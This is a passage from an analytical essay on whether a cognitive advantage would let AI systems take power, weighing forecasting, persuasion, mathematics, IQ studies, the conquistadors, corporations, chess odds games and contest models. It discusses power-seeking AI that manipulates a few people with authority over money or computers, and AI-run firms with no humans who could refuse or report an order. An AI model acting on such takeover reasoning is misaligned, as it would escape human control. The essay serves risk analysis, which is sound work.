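| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points over the bots in the latest season is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). They did better individually, with four of the ten beating every bot, though nine of the ten had done so in the spring. Combining more bots didn't help much, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten.

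In the spring season, the teams had 99 questions in common, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus reported that the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of these questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though these samples were small.

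The professionals may also have been using AI. De Neufville says top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Metaculus professionals do this, FutureEval is close to the comparison Grace asked for, between AI working alone and people with AI tools. On that reading, people with AI tools are keeping up with AI alone but are no longer clearly ahead.

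#### Matching humans and surpassing them

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans has held so far. On the best evidence, AI has only matched trained humans. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them in the spring season ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a large AI lead was unlikely then.

But a year earlier the bots were 20 points behind. If irreducible error is limiting them, their score should stay close to zero over the next few seasons. If AI just happens to be at human level in 2026, the score should keep rising. The small improvement between spring and summer fits either explanation.

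Some evidence also suggests that the best human forecasters have not reached the limit of possible accuracy. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year. AI solved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. A single surprise could be bad luck, but a better forecaster could correct for errors that keep going in the same direction.

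Alexander believes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. He is less sure about conditional ones, such as how the result would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them, and experts told him that it was still behind the top superforecasters. Conditional questions matter more for power than ordinary ones, because anyone choosing between plans needs to know the likely results of each. They are also hard to score, since only one of the alternatives happens. The institute is trying to solve this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

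Even a small advantage in accuracy can be worth a lot in a contest. Suppose a prediction market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and the true chance is 65%. A trader who knows this improves on the market's expected Brier score by only 0.0025, but makes an average profit of 5 cents on every 60, or about 8%. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a forecasting start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months of this kind of trading. Alexander believes him, but founders whose AI lost money have less reason to publicize their results. If every trader had the same system, the price would rise to 65 cents and the profit would disappear.

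AI forecasts are also much faster. de Neufville estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. To research one question, Preseen's system had to read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville thinks speed is AI's main advantage, because people often rely on judgement only when proper analysis would take too long. Speed may be unnecessary for any single forecast about next year's election, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but someone comparing a thousand possible plans could use AI to forecast the results of each, and could not hire superforecasters to do the same.

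### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is harder to test. They limit it to persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which they think many experiments fail to measure. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which researchers tested how well language models could influence people. In some tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the model, with nothing at stake. In others, they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without being persuaded by an AI. The researchers acknowledged that their tests were unrealistic in this way. Such experiments can't establish whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous, even if they show that it can change opinions.

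A better test would randomly assign people to an AI or to a skilled human persuader who is paid more for succeeding. Each would try to persuade them to give up something they badly want to keep. Researchers can run this test with small sums of money, but risking anyone's savings or career would be hard to justify.

It is also unclear whether acting "against their own self-interest" includes being deceived. People who hand their savings to a fraudster usually think they are making a good investment. If such cases count, human fraudsters succeed regularly, and an AI that told more convincing lies to more people could plausibly do better. Even the best human persuaders rarely succeed if the phrase covers only people who know they are harming themselves. That might mean that no persuader could do much better, or that humans are bad at a task something else could do well.

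Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. Limited patience may be more than a minor weakness in persuasion, because a human persuader gets tired and has other people to see, while an AI could talk to the same person every evening for a year. An AI seeking power also wouldn't need to be persuasive on average, since it might need only a few people with authority over money or computers and could keep trying until it found some who gave in.

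### Mathematics

Mathematics has none of the noise that limits forecasting, because a proof is either valid or it isn't, and a good mathematician with enough time can check it. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes ten research-level problems that leading mathematicians chose to test AI. The best model got six or seven basically right in June 2026, when AI still looked like a useful but badly flawed assistant.

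In October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Almost all came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026), so people contributed little beyond choosing the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) note that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with one exception. By a very rough estimate, each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

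According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the leading AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens in a few months. AI went from flawed assistant to superhuman problem-solver in mathematics within a few months, whereas it took two years to match professional forecasters and may or may not surpass them.

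Grace pointed out in 2022 that in a field like this, an AI only slightly better than the best human could be ahead of all humans combined. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Then humanity as a whole can't solve it either, and the first AI that can is one step ahead of all of us. Her reasoning works best where progress depends on a few very able people, and badly for something like the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years. Having the mathematician John von Neumann among them did not make the work quick, and an AI slightly cleverer than him would not have done so either.

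These results are evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's broader prediction, but they aren't decisive, because the two allowed for a few tasks at which AI would far surpass people. How much the results count against the prediction depends on how many other tasks resemble mathematics. A failed attempt at mathematics does almost no harm, unlike a failure at most other tasks. OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 problems and produced results for roughly 9% of them, and its failures on the rest harmed nobody. A government or an AI that failed at nine political schemes out of ten would use up money and allies and warn its opponents.

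Mathematicians with the right tools can get the same answers, as Grace's argument implies, but the tools are hard to get. OpenAI had not released the model behind its 372 results. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, settled the Riemann hypothesis with Claude models that the company used internally. Mathematicians elsewhere could use only the AI that companies had already put on sale.

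## How much power has a cognitive advantage brought in the past?

Whenever one group has gained power over another, it is hard to tell how much better thinking contributed, because the winners usually also had better tools or more allies. For example, mathematicians outside OpenAI and Anthropic fell behind in 2026 because they couldn't use the best models, not because of their own ability.

### Humans and other animals

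The argument that AI would dominate humans as humans dominate gorillas assumes that humans became dominant by being more intelligent, which Grace thinks is mostly wrong. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of what Bob has came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, who shared and accumulated their discoveries. Bob's society is also far better at coordinating, because it has banks and instant messages, while Alice's tribe might occasionally meet others to trade.

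The dates support Grace's argument. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, with much the same brain, but has farmed for only about the last 12,000.

She adds that species of every level of intelligence live side by side, and that elephants have not won any sort of victory over gnats. The gnat example is weaker, since humans don't really dominate gnats either.

But culture can't be the whole explanation. A gorilla brought up in Bob's house would have the same books, shops and neighbours as Bob but could make little use of them. Some difference in the brain, perhaps mainly the capacity for language, allowed humans to build up a culture. If a species either has that capacity or lacks it, humans gained an enormous amount by crossing a single threshold, and a mind further above it would not necessarily gain as much again.

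AI systems are already above it. Unlike Alice, language models begin with much of what Bob's society knows, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. Grace accepts this, and her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating. They can also pass knowledge on more easily, since a copy of an AI model has everything the original learned, while training a surgeon takes many years and doesn't always work.

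Some of what people inherit isn't written down, however. They pick up habits and customs by living among others, and a factory reflects decisions that even its owner couldn't explain. Bob's power also depends on his society letting him hold a job, own property and vote. People may not let AI systems do these things.

Grace also points out that a person twice as clever as anyone else doesn't get technology that is twice as good. The person can only earn more and buy more of the technology everyone else uses. An AI system whose earnings go to its owner couldn't buy more.

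### Clever people and average ones

Alice and Bob differ in culture as well as intelligence. People in the same country at the same time have much the same culture to draw on, so comparing them gives a better idea of what intelligence adds.

Income is the easiest outcome to measure. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, used a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979. Among 7,403 of them, each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, after he held other factors constant. At that rate, a 30-point difference in IQ would correspond to about $7,000 to $18,500 a year. Macmillan's textbook figure *Smart and rich?* gives the correlation between IQ and income in this sample as 0.30, so IQ accounts for about 9% of the variation in income. Zagorsky found no strong relationship between IQ and total wealth. Ohio State University's *You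 Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that 11% of those with IQs above 125 occasionally missed bill payments.

Other studies give intelligence a larger role. In a meta-analysis, the sociologist Tarmo Strenze found that intelligence was a powerful predictor of education, occupation and income, but not an overwhelmingly better one than school grades or the parents' social position (abstract reprinted on the blog Dienekes, 2006). Strenze (2015) writes in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* that even after decades of research, nobody entirely understands why intelligence and success go together.

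Income is only a rough measure of power. Swedish records provide a better one, because the military used to give almost every man a cognitive test at about 18, and researchers can match those scores to the men's later careers.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) did this for 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 became chief executives. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) did it for politicians, using records of more than 200,000 candidates for local and national office, about 50,000 of whom won seats. Test scores were available only for the men. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) covered the wages of 59,000 men. The table shows how far above the average man each group scored on cognitive tests, counting one standard deviation as 15 IQ points.

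| Group | Study | Lead in standard deviations | Lead in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | Dal Bó and colleagues | 0.68 | 10 |
| Members of parliament | Dal Bó and colleagues | 0.84 | 13 |
| Median chief executive of a large company | Adams and colleagues | about 0.95 | 14 |
| Men earning over €60,000 a year | Keuschnigg and colleagues | about 1 | 15 |

Cognitive advantages of this size are quite common. About one Swedish man in six scored higher than the median chief executive of a large company. Doctors, lawyers and engineers scored slightly higher on average than those executives.

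Keuschnigg and colleagues found that in Sweden, ability rises with wages up to about €60,000 and then levels off, with the top 1% of earners scoring slightly worse than the men just below them. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found instead that ability rises most steeply among the highest earners, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The two teams disagree less about the gap between top and median earners. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% were about one standard deviation above the median earner in ability, which is close to the Swedish figure.

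A modest cognitive lead can still greatly improve someone's chances of gaining political power. If the scores of Swedish members of parliament form a bell curve as wide as the general population's, a man with an IQ of 130 is about five times as likely to become a member as a man with an IQ of 100. Family background doesn't explain most of this difference, because elected politicians also scored well above their own siblings. But the parliament has only 349 seats, so a man with an IQ of 130 still has almost no chance of winning one.

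Other traits matter too. Military psychologists interviewed the men and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. These ratings predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive tests did. Height also helped. By the weights Adams and colleagues calculated, an extra centimetre was worth about 0.9 IQ points.

Even together, the three traits left most of the outcome unexplained. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of them than the median chief executive of a large company. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and the traits accounted for only about a tenth of that premium. Adams and colleagues found over 100 times as many men with equally good traits in lower management as in charge of large companies, and they doubt that so many of them didn't want to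 be promoted.

### Do humans differ too little?

A superintelligent machine's lead over humans might be far larger than 15 IQ points, so evidence from within the human range may not apply to it at all. By Zagorsky's higher estimate, someone with an IQ of 200 would earn about $62,000 a year more than the average person, but this assumes that income keeps rising with IQ at the same rate far beyond anyone he studied.

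Grace doesn't accept that humans are nearly identical. She puts the gap between the best and worst chess players at about 2,000 Elo points. The gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses from an internet forum. So the human range may be wide even compared with the gap between amateur and random play. Progress in computer chess also suggests a wide range, since computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997.

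This only partly answers the objection. On those figures, the human range could be somewhat narrower than the gap below it or five times as wide. Much of the range also comes from practice, so it doesn't show how much human brains differ. Finally, Grace compares the human range with the space below it, whereas a superintelligent machine would be above that range.

Chess shows that someone can be vastly better than other people at one difficult task and gain little power from it. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 points above an opponent should score 100,000 times as much as the opponent. Yet when former world chess champion Garry Kasparov tried to run for president of Russia in 2007, he withdrew, saying he couldn't rent a hall for the nomination meeting the law required.

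A better reason to distrust the human evidence is that people have so little time for an advantage to grow. Grace knows of no reason to think intelligence eventually outweighs other advantages, but it could if it made its owner's resources grow faster. Suppose a clever investor has $1 million and earns 7% a year, while a less clever one has $100 million and earns 5%. After a 40-year career, the less clever investor would still have 47 times as much. The clever one would need about 244 years to catch up. An AI system might last that long, or might find investments that grew much faster.

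Clever people also rarely act as a group. Grace remarks that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world", but Mensa has never tried to be one. Its members have different interests and mostly join to meet each other, whereas many copies of one AI system might have the same goal.

### The conquistadors

Laws and customs limit what clever people can take from their neighbours, but they did little to restrain sixteenth-century European conquerors. In *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes three of them. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire about two years after he landed in Mexico. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor and conquered Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean, which gave Portugal a strong hold on the region's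 trade.

Kokotajlo argues that a group can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined. The estimate that a billion-dollar AI project would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity assumes something close to the opposite. The conquistadors were far weaker than the societies they took over, and he thinks their technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. Horses, steel armour and guns were new to the Aztecs, who could still kill a man in armour. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left.

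He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, including knowing which promises they could break and how to persuade local people to join them. An AI system might therefore need only a similar advantage in cunning and somewhat better technology, even if it began with a tiny share of the world's resources.

But the conquistadors had a lot of local help. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. Spaniards made up about 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been about the same size. Tlaxcala, the city that became Cortés's main ally, was already considering rebellion when he took shelter there. Kokotajlo can reply that winning allies is part of diplomacy, and the Spanish did later betray these allies and take over the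 whole region. But steering a war between two large native armies is a different achievement from defeating an empire with a thousand men.

Disease weakened the empires too, and scholars such as Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond attribute much of the conquests' success to it. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war and destroyed the Aztec army's chain of command. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession.

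Kokotajlo replies that disease can't have reduced the empires' strength by more than about 90%, so a force that seemed to defeat an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have defeated one 1,000 times its size. But this assumes that an army loses strength in proportion to its numbers, and an army without commanders may hardly be able to fight.

Disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's success, because it gave the Portuguese no comparable advantage in Asia. But his conquests are the least like a takeover. He captured trading ports with the help of ships armed with cannon, and did not conquer the great inland empires.

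The conquistadors may also have been lucky. Kokotajlo thinks three such successes, from neighbouring countries and within a few decades, are too many to be a coincidence. His other argument, that the conquistadors had few failures, is less convincing. Pánfilo de Narváez, another conquistador, marched inland through Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Kokotajlo isn't a historian, but he later read several histories of the conquests and said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

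Even if he is right about cunning, the advantage probably wasn't cognitive in the sense that matters for AI. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the conquistadors as people who came to dominate others through fairly small advantages, without significantly different brains. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes AI more worrying, since it could differ from us much more. But if the brains were the same, these conquests can't show how much power a better brain would bring.

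Kokotajlo himself attributes the invaders' cunning to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent over a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. This is the kind of advantage Bob has over Alice. An AI system could learn from the whole history of conquest, but so could the people defending against it. The Aztecs had no such warning, but when American warships reached Japan in 1853, the Japanese already knew that Britain had recently defeated China. Japan adopted Western weapons and industry and kept its independence.

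### Corporations

A company made one of the largest conquests in history. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal after persuading Mir Jafar, a commander in the ruler's army, to change sides. The company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes and went on to rule much of India until the British government took over in 1858.

Modern corporations have not taken control in this way, although they can do things that no individual could, such as building an airliner. Grace tests the argument that AI would take over by replacing "AI system" with "corporation", and most of it still seems to work. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to make those goals match exactly what people want. If greater ability brings power, corporations should gradually take control of the future. They do cause serious problems, but people don't generally expect them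 to end human control. Grace argues that if something about corporations prevents them from taking over, anyone making the argument about AI must explain why the same thing wouldn't restrain AI systems.

She suggests that corporations may be too disorganised or not intelligent enough, or that people can restrain them because they are made up of people. The last is probably the most important difference. A company that plans a crime needs employees to carry it out, and any of them might refuse or go to the police. Its directors can also go to prison. The East India Company had fewer restraints of this kind because it had its own army and operated months away from London by sea.

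Corporations are also limited in the kind of intelligence they have. A company can divide a problem among thousands of people, but at least one of them has to be able to understand each part. An AI system with ideas no person could understand would have an advantage that no company has had.

Size matters too. Walmart employs about two million of the world's more than three billion workers, and it has to deal with governments and other large companies. AI systems might eventually do most of the world's thinking, and Grace believes that whether they could take over probably depends on how much of it they do in total.

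If an AI system had about the abilities of a large company and faced similar legal limits, the record of corporations would be fairly reassuring. That record becomes less reassuring as companies replace their employees with AI. A company run entirely by copies of one model would have no human employees who might refuse an order or report it to the police.

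## How much can better thinking make up for fewer resources?

Chess players can test how far skill makes up for missing pieces, whereas nobody can rerun the Spanish conquests without the invaders' horses or local allies. If a strong player starts without a knight and the games come out even, the gap in skill is worth one knight. Players call this giving odds, and they have long used it to make uneven games interesting. The best chess programs are now far stronger than any human, so odds games can also show how much a superhuman player can give up without losing its advantage.

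### An amateur with an extra queen

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. On the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, titotal was rated about 1,100 and Stockfish about 3,549. With equal pieces, a player that far behind has roughly one chance in 1.3 million. Removing pieces from Stockfish's side changed the results a great deal.

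| Missing from Stockfish's side | Amateur's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 games out of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | Won about 2%, with the first win after some 50 games |
| Knight | Lost every game |

The amateur won with an extra queen by avoiding obvious blunders and exchanging pieces. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, the amateur started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides had exchanged their knights and bishops, the count was 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with.

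Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, but they were far more useful. A rook starts in the corner and usually joins the game late, so titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms at first, and had usually lost most of the advantage before the rook could do anything.

The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superintelligent machine to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details don't matter because the amateur will lose. By the same reasoning, Stockfish should have beaten titotal even without its queen, but it didn't. So some disadvantages are too large for any amount of chess skill to overcome.

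But the experiment is weak evidence about how large they have to be, because Stockfish plays badly when it is missing pieces. It chooses the move that works best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against them, so it tends to choose the one that loses most slowly. A human master would set traps instead, even ones that would worsen the position if the amateur saw through them.

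### Programs that expect mistakes

In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured how much this matters using Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program. Two versions of Leela played without a queen against the same opponent. The ordinary version predicted better replies from its opponent the longer it searched. In the other version, Joshi froze the estimate of the opponent's replies after a set number of positions, so the predicted replies still included mistakes however far ahead Leela searched. The table shows how often each version won.

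| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search | Search that expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond some point, more computing made the ordinary version win fewer of these games. It found replies to its own traps that its real opponent would often have missed, so it stopped setting them. Leela's odds-playing bots gained about 150 rating points against people online when they adopted the new search.

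Leela's developers had already trained it for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that they used games in which Leela played without a knight against a program that imitated strong human players. The new version then played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2. The best earlier result in official matches of this kind was by another program, Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters.

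Leela therefore scored 83% and Komodo 33%. If their opponents had been equally strong, this would be an improvement of about 400 Elo points. The comparison is rough, since Leela's match was unofficial and against only one grandmaster, but later results also suggest a large improvement. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports Leela's matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, Leela won 14–2 without a knight and 9.5–4.5 without a rook. It drew a match without a queen in even faster games.

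This weakens any argument that uses the games with Stockfish to estimate how much extra skill makes up for a missing piece. A program with no better understanding of ordinary chess could overcome a much larger material handicap once it had a good model of its opponents' mistakes. An AI system might likewise need a smaller general advantage over people if it understood them well.

### Time to think

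In November 2025, 19 players met in Jerusalem to play slow games against Leela (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*). Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers owned by Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs its odds bots, with up to 12 games running at once on a single chip.

In 31 of the games, Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2,166, well above most club players. Its 71% score corresponds to a rating of 2,321. Against players with master titles, its rating was higher, at 2,417. One reason is that Leela treats every opponent as strong enough to score 50% against it, so it often allows an early draw by repetition. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

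Leela Chess Zero estimates that a human needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even in slow games when Leela starts without one rook, and about 2,600 when it starts without one knight. A rating of 2,400 is the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, and 2,600 is the level of a strong grandmaster. This event provides less support for the knight estimate, since Leela played only two games without a knight and won both.

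The five human winners simplified their positions, much as titotal had. The chess site Lichess measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's, and all five scored at least 97%. Some players lost with accuracy above 90%. Even with an extra rook, players had to avoid serious mistakes for a whole game while Leela kept the position complicated.

Playing blitz without a rook, Leela had achieved a performance rating of 2,909 against some of the world's top 50 players, about 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Over 40 moves, the humans in Jerusalem had about 25 times as long to think as a player in a typical blitz game. Leela moved quickly in both cases, so the extra time helped only the humans.

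The 600-point gap may overstate how much the extra time helped. Most of the players in Jerusalem were young and improving, so their official ratings were probably too low, which made Leela's performance look worse. If we count only the games against titled players, the gap falls to about 490 points, close to the usual estimate of 500 for the difference in quality between blitz and slow chess.

Even so, extra thinking time is worth a lot of material. According to Leela Chess Zero, a human must be close to International Master level to break even in blitz when Leela has no queen, which is roughly the level needed in slow games when Leela has no rook. For a player of that strength, having 25 times as long to think is worth about as much as starting with an extra queen instead of an extra rook, a difference Kaufman puts at around four pawns.

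Small amounts of time matter too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela played without its queen and its opponent played without one knight. When players had three minutes for the whole game, Leela scored over 86% against strong opponents. The organiser then allowed them one extra second per move, and Leela's performance rating fell by more than 100 points. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra seconds gave players over a minute more in those games. Players had also gained experience by then, which probably explains some of the change.

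Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize. He had a losing record on his first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14, and he said that earlier practice against Leela without its queen had helped. Lichess uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why opponents can learn to do better. Always playing paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock, but it loses once the opponent notices and switches to scissors. Leela's traps likewise depend on people repeating the same mistakes.

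### Material is worth more to people who can use it

An extra piece is worth more rating points when the players are stronger. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an International Master, about 600 when the weaker player is rated around 1,800, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds. Beginners give away pieces so often that starting with an extra one hardly matters.

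Hintze tested this in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* by setting Stockfish to 20 strengths and having it play itself with various pieces missing. Weak and strong settings both lost more rating points than average ones, unlike the pattern Kaufman describes. But the weakest setting was rated about 1,600, so the results don't show what happens among beginners, and Hintze warns that no program plays like a human.

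People disagree about AI along the same lines. Those who think humans handle large conflicts competently expect our money, factories and armies to help a great deal against a more intelligent opponent. Those who think humans are more like eight-year-olds playing chess expect us to waste most of that advantage.

The kind of resource missing also matters. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess lost repeatedly to Leela when it had no queen, but beat it within about nine games when it had a queen and no knights or bishops. By the usual count, the knights and bishops are worth 12 points together and the queen is worth 9. The commenter thought the number of options mattered more than the points, because a program with few pieces can't create many complications, and a careful beginner can check most of its threats. If this generalises,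 limiting what an AI system can do may be more effective than an equally costly increase in the resources of the people opposing it.

### One champion against thousands

Extra people are a resource too, and chess players have tested whether many weaker players can match one very strong one. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their side's moves. He won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

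Coordination, as well as voting, helped the crowd do so well. The organisers had recruited four young players to recommend moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a running record of the analysis that people posted online. She received ideas from grandmasters stronger than herself because she was already combining everyone else's. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

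Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated chess player, played a larger crowd in 2025. The starting position was random, so neither side could rely on memorised openings, and each had 24 hours per move. The crowd forced a draw after 32 moves with the help of five coaches, TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Chess.com, which hosted the game, had predicted a clear win for Carlsen, according to LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw*.

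The crowd nearly lost a piece on its fifth move. About 35% voted for a blunder, and the better move won by only 700 votes. Players cast about 508,000 votes in all, or roughly 16,000 per move.

This near miss shows why adding people helps less than it might seem. If each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two moves and their errors are unrelated, a crowd of 16,000 will almost certainly choose correctly. But a move that misleads one amateur often misleads thousands of others for the same reason. More votes then add little, and the crowd depends on somebody noticing the mistake and persuading the rest.

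Crowds don't reliably get a draw. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat about 70,000 people in 2024, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. Carlsen beat a crowd from Norway in 2014 but drew with another in 2002, when he was 11. These games suggest that an organised crowd can make up for some difference in skill, but they don't show how much, because the crowds had experts advising them and nobody knows how those experts would have done alone with as much time.

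Extra people also help little in chess, because a team of 50,000 still makes only one move per turn, whereas 50,000 soldiers or factory workers can all act at once. Models of conflict account for many people acting at once.

### Effectiveness times resources

Economists describe wars, lawsuits and election campaigns with contest functions, which turn each side's efforts into its chance of winning. The most common kind depends on the ratio between the two sides. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that each side's resources can also be multiplied by a number for how effectively it uses them. If *S* is one side's effectiveness times its resources and *T* is the same quantity for its opponent, then

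chance that the first side wins = *S*^*m* / (*S*^*m* + *T*^*m*)

The exponent *m* describes how much the outcome depends on strength rather than luck. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya call a contest with a low exponent "noisy". The contest becomes a lottery as *m* approaches zero, and the stronger side becomes certain to win as *m* grows.

A side with a tenth of its opponent's resources must be ten times as effective to have an even chance, whatever the value of the exponent *m*. How effective it must be to have a 90% chance depends heavily on *m*.

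| Exponent *m* | Chance of winning if equally effective | Effectiveness needed for a 50% chance | Effectiveness needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 10 times | 810 times |
| 1 | 9% | 10 times | 90 times |
| 2 | 1% | 10 times | 30 times |

Luck gives the weaker side some chance of winning, but it also makes a safe victory very hard to secure. An AI system that could try repeatedly without serious losses might do well in a contest where luck plays a large part, but one that could try only once would need a much larger advantage to be confident of success.

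Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula that allows for a draw by adding a constant to the denominator. With *m* at 1, if each side has a strength of 10 and the constant is 20, each has a 25% chance of winning and there is a 50% chance of a draw. Doubling one side's strength raises its chance of winning to only 40%. Draws matter because dominance requires a lasting victory, while people need only avoid losing control permanently.

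Hirshleifer argues that the ratio of the two sides' resources suits conflicts with full information and nowhere to hide, where weapons remain equally effective throughout. If there are refuges, or the winner becomes tired and distracted, he thinks the difference between their resources is a better guide. Under his formula based on the difference, a side that commits nothing can still keep part of the prize. With one parameter value he considers, it keeps about 12% against an opponent that commits 100 units. A defeated population scattered across the world might similarly keep some freedom of action, and so might an AI system with copies in many places.

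### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a more specific model of battle. It ignores luck and calculates how quickly each side destroys the other, which depends on how many fighters can take part at once. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes two extremes of group battle. Fighters may meet in a series of duels while the rest of the larger group waits, or the larger group may gang up on isolated opponents.

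Lanchester's linear law says that in a series of duels, an army's strength is its number of fighters multiplied by the effectiveness of each. If 100 soldiers face 1,000, each of the 100 must defeat ten opponents on average, so they need to be ten times as effective.

When everyone can shoot at once, numbers count twice. Let *A* and *B* be the sizes of two armies, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. Then

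d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

so each army shrinks in proportion to the number of enemies still shooting. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the battle. The army with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers therefore wins. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* gives the same result, that strength rises with the square of numbers but only linearly with fighting ability.

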